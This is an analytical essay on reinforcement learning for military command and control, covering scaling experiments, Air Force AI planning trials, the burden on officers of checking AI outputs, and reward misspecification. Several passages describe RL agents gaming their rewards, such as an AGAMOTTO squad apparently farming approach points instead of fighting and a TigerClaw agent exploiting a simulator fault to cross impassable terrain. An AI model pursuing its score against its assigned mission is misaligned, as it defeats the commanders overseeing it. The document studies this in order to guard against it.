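Most of the evidence on larger forces comes from Scotty Black, a U.S. Marine Corps officer who did his doctorate at the Naval Postgraduate School. He used Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulator with a hexagonal grid. Each unit starts with 100 strength points. Blue gains a point for each point of damage it inflicts, loses one for each it suffers, and earns more for every turn it holds a city. The opponent follows a short script. It attacks an adjacent enemy if there is one, and otherwise moves towards a city or an enemy, depending on which side is stronger.

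| Experiment | Units per side | Opponent | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlatl: fixed-size view, one shared policy | From 2–3 up to 6–12 | Scripted agent | The scripted agent playing Blue | Ahead on the 3 smallest boards, behind on the other 7 |
| Atlatl: learned managers, scripted units | 6 or 9 | Scripted agent | Scripted agent; RL for each unit | 490 points, against −1 and −603 |
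| Atlatl: three-level hierarchy | 9, 18 or 27 | Scripted agent | Scripted agent | −949 points, against 94 |
| ReLeGSim 2024 | Battalion scenarios of rising difficulty | Simulated defender | The same agent without rule-based guidance | Higher win rates, and the highest level in about a third of the steps |
| ReLeGSim 2025 | Up to 7 | Team following a fixed plan | Rewards for obeying a plan | Blocking forbidden moves worked better |

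The experiment with the fixed-size view shows the effects of growth most clearly, because Black and Darken repeated it on ten board sizes. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and tested it in 100,000 random games.

| Board | Units per side | Learned agent | Scripted agent | Random moves | Learned agent's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2–3 | 181 | 50 | −340 | 134% |
| 5 × 5 | 3–5 | 225 | 124 | −629 | 113% |
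| 6 × 6 | 3–6 | 88 | 125 | −724 | 96% |
| 8 × 8 | 4–8 | −395 | 131 | −948 | 51% |
| 10 × 10 | 5–10 | −620 | 135 | −1,158 | 42% |
| 12 × 12 | 6–12 | −909 | 129 | −1,365 | 31% |

The last column rescales the scores so that random play is 0% and the scripted agent is 100%. The learned agent lost its lead over the scripted agent at about six units a side, and at twice that size it scored closer to random play than to the script, which is only a few lines long. An agent that could see the full board did worse at every size, and by 12 × 12 it was almost indistinguishable from random play.

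The fixed-size view also worked better on the 3 × 3 board, even though it contains more numbers than the full view there (882 against 162), so compression cannot be the whole explanation. Black and Darken suggest that centring the view on the moving unit helps because the agent can apply what it learns in one part of the board to another.

The amount of training stayed the same as the battles grew, so this experiment measures how size affects performance under fixed training. It cannot show that RL would never manage the larger boards. Black and Darken expect the learned agent to keep its lead on larger boards if it trains for longer. The discount factor, which they set at 0.93 throughout, may also have hurt performance in the larger battles. If it applies at every unit's move, as the set-up suggests, an agent with more units would give less weight to future turns. A gain of 100 points four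 turns away would be worth about 42 points to an agent with three units, but only about 3 points to an agent with twelve.

Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown an AI agent significantly outperforming humans or scripted agents in wargaming, and they repeated the judgement about RL in 2025. It fits the larger Atlatl battles well but is too broad for the whole field, since the OpSim agent had already beaten a rule-based commander by a wide margin.

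### Learned managers and scripted soldiers

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) contains a partial exception, in which an RL manager directs each group of three scripted units. The manager picks one of 49 overlapping areas on a 10 × 10 board, and its units go there and fight according to their script. It chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived. A penalty discourages two managers from choosing the same area. This arrangement scored 490 points on a board where RL control of each separate unit scored −603.

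This large improvement makes sense, because the manager doesn't have to learn how to walk or shoot, and it makes few decisions, so it is easier to learn which ones worked. But the test was easy. Each of the five trained systems practised on ten starting positions, and Black and Darken tested it with the same scenario seed, so it apparently met those ten positions again. The 100,000 test games per system make the averages precise but don't add variety. Results also varied between systems, from 13 to 692 points. Black's 2024 dissertation had already reported the hybrid's success.

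The managers' decisions are tactical by the military definitions, although Black and Darken describe them as operational or strategic. A manager decides where three units should fight next, and it receives no information about why the city matters.

The most ambitious test also comes from Black's (2024) dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, which built three levels of control for a 20 × 20 board. Each commander picks an area for its three managers, each manager picks a smaller area inside it for its three units, and the units move and fight. Commanders and managers have nine options each, and units have seven. Black used the switching method at every level to choose among a mixture of scripted and RL policies.

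The full system lost heavily over 10,000 random games. Black also tested other combinations, and five of his results form a ladder in which one thing changes at a time:

| Commanders | Managers | Units | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Scripted | 94 |
| Scripted | Scripted | Scripted | −152 |
| Scripted | Switching | Scripted | −278 |
| Scripted | Switching | Switching | −916 |
| Switching | Switching | Switching | −949 |

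Adding ranks lowered the score by about 250 points even when every level was scripted. Replacing the scripted units at the bottom with switching units lowered it by almost 640 more, while changing the commanders lowered it by only 33. The order of the changes may affect these figures, but they fit the success of the hybrid, which also left the fighting to scripts. A system with RL policies at all three levels did worse still, scoring −1,670, while a simple scripted hierarchy that always went for the cities scored −9.

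The failure of the switching units is surprising, because one of their 11 policies was the script that scored 94. The selector could have chosen that script every time, so it must have picked worse policies. Its predictions had been accurate in tests on five-by-five boards, where they accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in final scores, but a unit's assigned area on the large board is only a small part of a much bigger battle. The predictions for commanders were poor even in testing, accounting for 50% to 68% of the variation.

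Black's training method probably also hurt performance. He trained one level at a time, because agents that all learn at once have to adapt to other agents that keep changing. But he trained the managers with simple scripted units and the commanders with scripted managers, so neither level had trained with the subordinates it was given in the final test. The commanders also trained for only 1 million steps, a tenth as many as the units, because their games took so long. Black did not retune the parts after joining them, and he concludes that more complexity does not always improve performance.

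### A German battalion commander

In ReLeGSim, one agent plays a battalion commander who has to capture a target area from a defender. In 2024, Möbius and colleagues trained it on a series of 12 levels, and it had to win 70% of its games at one level before moving to the next. In the first three levels, simple rule-based agents suggested moves, and training pushed the RL agent to copy them, with a pressure that gradually fell to zero. The guided agent learned faster than an unguided one and won more often in levels 4 to 8, the only later levels with published final results. It also won nearly all its games at level 3, where the rule-based agent it learned from, a flanking attacker, won only 45%.

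In a small fight, an RL agent again did better than a script, but as the levels got harder, win rates fell both with and without guidance. Möbius and colleagues say that only humans and RL agents succeed in their most complex scenarios, which are too complex for rules. That would contradict Black's findings, but Möbius's published comparison is between two RL agents, so it doesn't test the claim.

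In 2022 Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues also tried organising their agents in a hierarchy, adapting an idea from Google Research in which agents at different levels communicate in natural language. By 2025, Möbius and colleagues reported that a strict hierarchy had "proved difficult", because lower units struggled to balance obeying orders against improving their own tactical situation. The researchers instead kept a single agent and trained it first to win without a plan and then to carry out plans that people had drawn. Reaching the last level of training, with at most seven units a side, took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors.

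### Three kinds of scale

"Scalable" can refer to the number of simulated battles, the number of units under command, or the number of different missions.

Adding computers helps less with larger forces than it seems to, because the number of possible joint actions multiplies with each added unit, while each added computer only adds to the number of battles that can be run in parallel. There is strong evidence that more battles can be run. Black generated 198 million training examples for the unit-level predictions alone.

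The evidence that reinforcement learning can command more units is mixed for small forces and weak for larger ones. In Atlatl, a learned manager directing scripted units beat a script with six or nine units a side, in scenarios it had trained on. No version with learned policies beat the script with more units than that. AlphaStar is a counterexample, but it had human games to imitate and far more computing power than one graphics card provides.

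However, a small number of units can represent a sizable force. Seven companies make up a battalion, and a battalion commander does not give orders to many more units than that. Seven may therefore be enough for a system that advises a human headquarters. The Army Research Laboratory's goal for 2035 is more demanding because it includes detailed commands for mostly robotic forces. A company of robots might count as a hundred units rather than one.

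The evidence is weakest for scaling to more kinds of mission. In Atlatl the task is always to hold cities and damage the enemy, and in these ReLeGSim experiments it is to take or defend an area. Möbius and colleagues list other operational contexts for future research.

A richer simulator would at least make wider tests possible. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Military Simulations in Command*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and colleagues (2024) built an RL framework for Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator in which players manage resources and give orders to many units at once. Their agent learns by proximal policy optimization, a relative of A3C that limits how far each update can change the policy. The simulator's predecessor has users in the U.S. military and many NATO forces, and according to Black and Darken (2024) China's military modelled its own Mozi system on it,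 partly as a place to train AI agents. Access to a simulator with many missions does not guarantee a policy that can handle them. To show that a policy can, researchers would have to train one agent on some missions, such as air strikes and convoy escorts, and test it on another, such as a blockade.

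## Decision speed: training time, answering time and human checking time

If a policy can handle only one kind of mission, each new kind requires another policy, which can take days to train. The trained policy may answer in under a second, but an officer may need a quarter of an hour to judge whether the answer makes sense. A developer can therefore call the same system fast or slow, depending on which time they quote.

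It helps to keep three clocks apart. *Training time* is how long it takes to produce a policy. *Answering time* is how long the trained policy, or any other planning tool, takes to respond to a problem. *Checking time* is how long people need to decide whether they can use the response. A commander who has just received a mission has to wait for all the parts that apply:

total time = training time (if no existing policy fits) + answering time + options checked × checking time per option

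Most published claims about speed cover only the answering time.

### Thirty-six hours or five days

Narayanan and colleagues trained their OpSim agent on 482,000 simulated battles in 36 hours, using 75 parallel workers. They estimate that running the battles one after another would have taken 78 days, or about 14 seconds per battle. A TigerClaw battle lasts about eight hours in real time. If the training battles ran to full length, the agent trained on roughly 440 years of simulated fighting.

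Training was slower in StarCraft II, where Goecks and colleagues could run 12,800 battles, or 8 million training steps, a day with 35 workers. At that rate, the 40 million or more steps their agents needed would take at least five days and about 64,000 battles.

Narayanan and colleagues concluded that computing power was "not a showstopper" for AI in C2 after a second OpSim run converged in 37 hours, but Goecks and colleagues called the StarCraft rate "still not fast enough". A five-day wait is inconvenient for a laboratory but too long for a brigade that has to attack in two days. Training times vary widely between systems. A prototype called AGAMOTTO took 2.6 to 3.8 hours, while the German ReLeGSim agent took 12 days.

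These figures exclude the human work of setting up the battle and checking afterwards whether the agent relied on tricks. Goecks and colleagues found that an early agent was driving armour across impassable ground because of a fault in the simulator, and they note that such faults are often discovered only after training. Fixing one may mean training the agent again.

Smack Technologies, an American company that says it builds planning models with deep RL, relies heavily on this kind of labour. In Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, chief executive Andy Markoff says former officers watch a simulated war frame by frame and mark what would never happen. Once they have one good scenario, the company generates thousands of variations on it. He adds that the officers' knowledge goes out of date, so the company keeps needing new officers.

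Armies can do much of this training in peacetime. If a laboratory has spent a year training a policy on river crossings, with hundreds of maps and many mixes of forces, the policy needs no further training when the order to seize a bridge arrives. This works if the real bridge, enemy and mission resemble the ones in training. Goecks and colleagues therefore recommend varying the terrain, equipment and locations, but they call the amount of variety needed an open question.

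If the bridge were ten kilometres further north, the policy might need no retraining. A new kind of enemy drone would mean updating the simulator and retraining. A change of purpose would require a new reward function as well as a new training run. For example, if the division no longer wants to cross the bridge and only wants to stop the enemy using it, the old policy will still try to capture it intact. Starting from the old policy would probably be quicker than starting from nothing, but changes like these tend to come in the middle of a campaign, when a headquarters has the least time to wait.

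### What counts as an answer

Neither Army paper reports how long a trained policy takes to answer, but the training rate allows a rough estimate. Eight million steps a day across 35 workers is one step every 0.4 seconds per worker, including the time the simulator needs to move the units. So the agent probably gives an order in less than half a second.

The policy gives individual orders such as "move here", so to get a course of action (COA), a staff would have to run it through a whole simulated battle and write down what it did. In OpSim, that takes 14 seconds. Running 100 rollouts to see how often the plan fails takes about 23 minutes on one worker, or less than a minute on 39.

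The best-known measurements of answering time come from the U.S. Air Force. In 2025 it held three rounds of an experiment called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from private companies, built planning tools in about two weeks, and military crews worked on simulated problems with and without the tools.

The first round, in June, sped up a command staff's decisions sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The second round, in July, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target, called "match effectors". In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that people produced three options in about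 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

That comparison has led to several different speed-up figures. Dividing 16 minutes by eight seconds gives a 120-fold speed-up. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a figure of 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

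| Experiment | What the figure compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Average time for a staff to decide | 7 times |
| DASH-2 | Time to make recommendations, according to Ohlund | 16 times |
| DASH-2 | Time until a set of options is ready | 120 times |
| DASH-2 | Options produced per minute | 400 times |
| DASH-3 | Time to generate a COA | Up to 10 times |
| MASH (2026) | Tasks that one crew completed in the same time | 5 to 6 times |

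The largest speed gains, such as the 400-fold one, come from timing the software alone. When the measurement covers a crew using the software to finish a job, as in DASH-1 and MASH, the gain is still large, at five to seven times.

### Fast plans that would not work

Some of the DASH-2 options were unusable. Claude said the errors were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example: the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. He also said the software made errors at about the same rate as people. If crews working under pressure also get about 30% of their options wrong, the software is as accurate as they are, but someone still has to check its recommendations.

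In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full COAs. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan air strikes, move aircraft away from a damaged base, and protect a drifting warship. According to official results published by DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, people took around 19 minutes to generate COAs, and evaluators considered 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90% faster, and the best of them reached 97% on the same measure of viability and validity.

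A 90% cut would bring 19 minutes down to just under two minutes, but Ohlund also said the systems could generate COAs in under one minute. He may have been describing different tools or problems.

The viability figures compare the best tool (97%) with the crews in general (48%), when a fairer contest would match the best tool with the best crew. The Air Force also judged the plans itself, in an experiment it had designed to promote this kind of software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, and that one participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. He added that everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, and that the company with the 97% tool had cleaned up all the data and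 reworked the written guidance beforehand so that its software could use them.

So the result partly reflects preparation, and partly that software retains what it read an hour ago. That retention is an advantage in a headquarters, where people will also be tired and short of time. According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

DASH-3 also did not show whether the tools had overcome the trouble with clouds. Because of limits in the simulation, the organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore do well in September even if it still handled clouds as badly as July's tools had.

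No public evidence shows that any DASH tool used RL. The Air Force asked DefenseScoop not to name the companies and has not disclosed their methods. Breaking Defense described the first round's tools as "agentic AI", and the organisers of DASH-3 watched for hallucinations, a typical fault of language models, which suggests that at least some tools used such models. Smack works with the Air Force on plans for the next one to four days, but this does not show that it took part in DASH. The Army Research Laboratory's candidate for fast planning in 2026 is COA-GPT, which uses generative AI. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that COA-GPT's designers want to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The DASH results are good evidence that planning software can answer quickly, but they reveal very little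 about RL.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one tool that recommends what a crew could do about a target, a second that ranks the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third that adds the support each option needs. This sequence matters for checking because an error in the first tool's recommendations carries over to the other two.

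The Air Force has published hardly any data from MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says the analysis is "ongoing" and early trends resemble those of the previous rounds. The only number comes from Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the tool, or about one every ten minutes. He was comparing his team with its own performance a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force held another DASH round that July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account, gives no figures for speed or viability.

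### A hundred hours of reading

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If an officer spent one minute on each solution, checking one tool's output would take more than 100 hours. Each tool produced about 300 solutions per problem, so an answer that arrived in under ten seconds would take about five hours to check in full. One minute is an optimistic estimate for catching the typical error, which is choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

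Nobody would read them all. The tools ranked their options, and Ohlund said they could rank them by the commander's intent and the changing situation. An officer who reads only the top three for each problem has 60 options to check, which takes an hour at the same rate. That is manageable, but the officer has seen only 1% of the output and relies on the ranking being right about the rest.

Looking at a tool's three top-ranked options instead of one gains an officer almost nothing when the options share a mistake. Suppose 30% of the tool's options are unviable. If the errors were independent, the chance that all of the top three were bad would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. But a tool that ignores clouds makes that mistake in every option, so on a cloudy day its top three may all be infrared weapons.

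Filters have a similar weakness. A filter removes options that break a rule, such as a strike beyond an aircraft's range, and this can save a lot of reading. But it catches only the errors that someone wrote a rule for. It can also throw out a good plan because of one wrong database entry, and the officer never learns that the plan existed.

An RL system would naturally rank plans by expected return, so any flaw in the reward function carries over to the ranking. In the StarCraft version of TigerClaw, a plan that destroys one extra Red unit would rank above an otherwise equal plan that takes Objective Lion, because Lion earns no points. Reading further down the list might help a little, but seeing the best plan of each kind, such as one attack by road and one upstream, and running a separate check that uses other data would help more.

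People check best when they already have a rough idea of the answer. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for starting with narrow tasks because operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the result should look like. But such tools are most attractive where people lack that intuition. At DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would not automatically think of using a satellite in place of an aircraft, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool can suggest the satellite to him, but he is poorly placed to notice if it is the wrong choice.

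The same problem affects the DASH-3 result. If fewer than half of a crew's own options are viable, it is hard to see why the crew would reliably recognise the bad ones among a machine's. (People may also check less carefully when they are short of time, which is a problem of supervision more than of speed.)

A crew that needs 19 minutes to plan by hand and gets machine options in one minute has 18 minutes to check them before it loses all the time it saved, enough for three options at six minutes each. This comparison slightly understates the time the machine saves, because plans made by hand need checking too. But the people who wrote a plan know why they chose the route and the weapons, while someone reviewing a machine's plan may have to work that out.

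### Do faster decisions win battles?

The Air Force's case for this work, in Henley's account of MASH, is that the joint force "must make decisions faster than any adversary". If an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for ten minutes, a crew that takes 19 minutes to plan a strike will always miss it, however good the plan. A crew that takes one minute has a chance of hitting it, and if the crew keeps planning that quickly, the enemy has to spend its time reacting.

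*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the argument to whole headquarters. It describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for modern war, and large central staffs as vulnerable to Chinese attacks on their networks. Smack's Markoff makes a similar case for air campaigns. Against an enemy with strong air defences, he says, aircraft have to break in, strike and leave in a brief pulse. Planning one pulse now takes three to four days. He wants to cut that to minutes or seconds, then adjust the plan whenever an aircraft turns back or the weather changes.

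The reply is that planning is only one part of the cycle. Somebody has to find the target, approve the attack, and get forces into position. How much faster planning helps depends on how long the other parts take, as two invented cases show:

| Step | Brigade attacks a bridge | Aircraft overhead strikes a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy and report | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Plan | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
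| Approve | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Move and fire | 180 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 279 minutes | 15 minutes |

Faster planning would hardly matter at the bridge, where software that cut planning to one minute would let the brigade finish 18 minutes sooner, a saving of about 6%. It would matter a great deal against the launcher, where cutting planning to ten seconds would shorten the whole cycle from 15 minutes to about five.

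Several of the other steps are also slow in practice. Narayanan and colleagues described the Army's battle damage assessment, the work of finding out what an attack destroyed, as slow and out of step with the movement of units. A staff that doesn't know whether its last strike worked can produce a new plan in seconds and still target something already destroyed. Getting approval takes time as well. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber attack and can only prepare options for a general. The Air Force's model of command and control contains 52 types of decision, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop. DASH-3 tested one of those 13, and MASH tested three.

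The supply of weapons may be the firmest limit. In Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), Markoff recalls the battle for Mosul in 2016, where he had thousands of possible targets and never enough weapons. He had to decide which targets were worth a bomb and which bombs to hold back in case something more important appeared. Better judgement about which target to leave alone would have helped him much more than generating 300 more ways to drop the same bomb.

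Omega, a planning tool from Markoff's company, is meant to help arrange strikes over a month or two. Markoff divides military planning into three horizons. Planning the next month or more can take people a month, and planning the next one to four days takes one to four days. Immediate decisions already take only a few seconds because no more time is available. On his account, software can save the most time on the longest plans. Those plans also deserve the most checking, because a mistaken priority in them can waste weeks of scarce munitions.

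Faster answers can be useful even when they don't speed up the battle. If a staff has two hours and gets its first options in one minute, it can spend most of the remaining time looking for flaws in those options, asking for different ones, and sending early warnings to the units that will have to move. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She and her colleagues still had to complete them, and the 90% figure does not include the time that takes.

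## When the agent's score and its assigned mission come apart

An RL agent can produce a plan that fails the mission even when its training has gone perfectly, because it maximizes its score rather than the mission objective the score was written to represent. Researchers call a mismatch between the two *reward misspecification*. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs whenever the reward ranks outcomes differently from how the designers would rank them. A single pair of outcomes ranked in the wrong order is therefore enough to show that a reward is misspecified.

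### Thirty points for staying put

In the StarCraft version of TigerClaw, crossings, kills and losses all count for 10 points, up or down. Goecks and colleagues write that the crossing points are for "the Blue Force", which could mean one payment for the whole force. On that reading, and ignoring the discount factor, take two invented battles. In the attack, Blue crosses, destroys five Red units and loses four, which scores 10 + 50 − 40 = 20. In the stand-off, Blue never leaves the near bank, destroys four Red units and loses one, which scores 40 − 10 = 30. Blue's orders were to cross, and the battle in which it doesn't cross scores higher. (If every unit that crosses earns 10 points, the attack moves ahead once three units are over.)

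The obvious fix is a larger reward for crossing, say 30 points. The attack then scores 40 and beats the stand-off. But the fix should also be tested on two more battles. In one, the rush, Blue crosses and destroys two Red units but loses four of its own, leaving too little to hold the far bank. Most commanders would prefer the other, the wait, in which Blue stays back until its artillery arrives and neither side loses anything.

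| Battle | Crossing worth 10 | Crossing worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: crosses, destroys 5, loses 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Stand-off: stays put, destroys 4, loses 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Rush: crosses, destroys 2, loses 4, cannot hold | −10 | 10 |
| Wait: no crossing, no losses on either side | 0 | 0 |

The old weights ranked the wait above the rush, but the new ones rank the rush higher. No other value for the crossing ranks both pairs correctly, because the attack beats the stand-off only if a crossing is worth more than 20 points, and the wait beats the rush only if it is worth less than 20. If the designer cuts a kill to 5 points, any crossing value between 25 and 30, such as 28, ranks both pairs correctly. Another pair of battles might rule out that whole range.

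A crossing is valuable only if Blue can hold the far bank, but a fixed reward for crossing is the same whether or not Blue can hold it. A designer can write a conditional rule, such as rewarding the crossing only if five units are still on the far bank an hour later, but has to think of the condition first. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the Pentagon, lists the precise definition of training among the problems that grow as military applications get broader.

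Comparing pairs of outcomes takes almost no effort and requires no training run. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this check on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each function allowed, and none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

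The same calculation works for an attack. Suppose waiting scores 0, a successful attack 20, and a failed one −40 (one Red unit destroyed, five Blue units lost). Attacking then has the higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above two in three, since 20 × 2/3 − 40 × 1/3 = 0. A commander may find it hard to say how many tanks a crossing is worth, but can probably say whether a two-in-three chance of success is good enough to attack.

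### A hole in the simulator and a fixed price for tanks

A simulator fault let armour cross impassable ground. Goecks and colleagues also worried that their policies would sacrifice units whenever doing so raised the final score, which a human commander might not accept.

Flawed rewards and flawed learning environments need different repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the two, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The hole in the terrain could be closed only by correcting the simulator, not by changing the value of a tank in the reward.

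Goecks and colleagues see a benefit here, because RL can help find a simulator's weak points. But this testing is lopsided. The agent finds faults that raise its score, such as a cliff that tanks can climb. If the simulator wrongly closes a usable crossing, the agent goes elsewhere, and nobody has much reason to notice the error.

The sacrifices are harder to deal with, because sacrificing units is sometimes right. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that running scores for casualties and territory can mislead, since a force may have to take losses now to gain a strategic location later. The flaw in TigerClaw seems to be that the points for losing and destroying units are fixed, so giving up one Blue unit to destroy two Red ones always gains 10 points, even if the Red units no longer matter to the battle. Goecks and colleagues found the penalty for losses difficult to balance against the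 other goals.

Black handled losses differently when training units in Atlatl. His formula multiplies each turn's gain by the share of Blue's original strength that survives, so a 20-point gain is worth 20 to an intact force and 10 to one that has lost half its strength. This rewards survival without assigning a value to each unit. But the formula also counts any negative turn score as zero, so a bad exchange brings no immediate penalty and only reduces later gains. Black also added 25 points at the end of the game because earlier research had found that this discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn.

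### AGAMOTTO: eight points and no kills

A prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point shows how far an agent's score can diverge from its assigned mission. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes the tool, which is meant to let the leader of a small unit test or generate a plan in the few hours before a mission. The leader marks positions and a route in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that soldiers already use, and the tool rebuilds the situation in a combat simulator called RIDE. In the test, one squad of about ten soldiers with small arms had to attack and destroy another in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center in California. The simulation had no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and the soldiers could not take cover in buildings.

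When the simulation replayed a leader's own plan, the squad followed its assigned route. Generating a plan was harder. The agent received only its own coordinates and the enemy's expected coordinates. It learned by soft actor-critic, which trains an actor and a critic, as A3C does, but also rewards the policy for staying varied. Training ran at 50 times normal speed on one consumer graphics card in a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer, because Corbett wanted equipment that a unit in the field could have. He set a limit of six hours, roughly the time that squads and platoons get for planning; early attempts had taken more than eight.

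| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the episode) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the episode) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Moving closer to the enemy, per decision | +0.002 |
| Moving away from the enemy, per decision | −0.0008 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Reaching the limit of 5,000 steps | 0 |

Corbett also mentions a small penalty at every step to encourage speed, but his list of rewards doesn't include one, and the agent receives no penalty for running out of time.

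He trained a baseline and four variants that each changed one thing. One removed a "curiosity" bonus for exploring, one lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), and one shortened the algorithm's time horizon. The fourth removed the points for kills and losses but kept the rewards for ending the battle, for distance and for collisions.

| Variant | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode | Training time |
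|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 hours |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 hours |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 hours |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| No kill or loss points | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 hours |

Every variant finished within six hours, but none learned to destroy the enemy squad reliably. The three highest-scoring variants killed nobody, and the only one that killed anyone earned no points for individual kills. Corbett does not say whether its one kill per episode was a soldier or a whole squad, but a soldier seems more likely, because he says no variant reached the ratio of kills to survivors that would count as success. He gives one figure per variant and no measure of spread, so the difference in kills could be due to chance.

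Corbett attributes this to training that settled too early on a *locally optimal* policy. Such a policy scores better than any slight variation on it, but worse than some very different plan, perhaps one a squad leader would think of. He concludes that soft actor-critic alone is unlikely to suit tactical units, and proposes methods that start by imitating the leader's own plan.

The list of rewards suggests a further explanation, which Corbett doesn't offer. An agent that moved closer to the enemy at all 5,000 steps would earn 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points and killing ten soldiers on the way adds 4.5, so a flawless victory brings 9.5 points from combat, but it also ends the episode and the rewards for approaching. In the three high-scoring variants nobody died on either side, and nothing else on the list earns points, so nearly all of their 7.75 to 8.66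 points must have come from approaching.

The squad may have kept approaching for so long without arriving because the reward depends on the direction of each move, not its length, and the penalty for moving away is less than half the reward for moving closer. A squad that alternated between the two would gain 0.0012 points per pair of moves, or 3 points over a full episode. It would gain more by taking many short steps forward and an occasional long one back. To reach 8.66 points over 5,000 decisions, it would have to move closer about 90% of the time. This explanation is a guess because Corbett does not publish the squad's paths.

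The comparison of 10 points with 5 also leaves out the discount factor of 0.99. With discounting, even collecting the approach reward forever is worth only 0.002 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 points, so an agent that expected to win a nearby fight would still do better to fight. But a fight with even odds is worth about 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0 points. An agent that has not yet learned to win therefore gains more by avoiding the fight, and so gets little practice at winning. If that is what happened, Corbett is right about the local optimum, and the approach reward helped to create it. Training again with a different approach reward would test this.

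Scores from different reward functions are not directly comparable, even within this experiment, because the variant that scored 2.04 could not earn points for individual kills. If the counts refer to soldiers, the full list would add 0.45 for the kill and subtract 0.25 for the losses, giving roughly 2.24. Usually no such conversion is possible. Goecks and colleagues' OpSim agent averaged 195 points, but that doesn't make it better than an AGAMOTTO agent with 8. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return separately. For a military agent, that would mean stating how often it destroyed the squad or took the objective, regardless of its score.

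### Paying for progress without paying for laps

AGAMOTTO's approach points are an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding small rewards to guide learning. These rewards help because an untrained squad wandering over a large map may never meet the enemy, and so never receive the 5 points it is supposed to learn from. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports the same problem in a simulated dogfight, where the agent scored only when it was close to the opponent and pointing almost straight at it. But each added reward also builds in a judgement about how to fight. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) therefore recommends a few rewards tied to the goal, as long as the agent can still reach them often enough to learn.

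In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a *potential*, Φ(s), which measures how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

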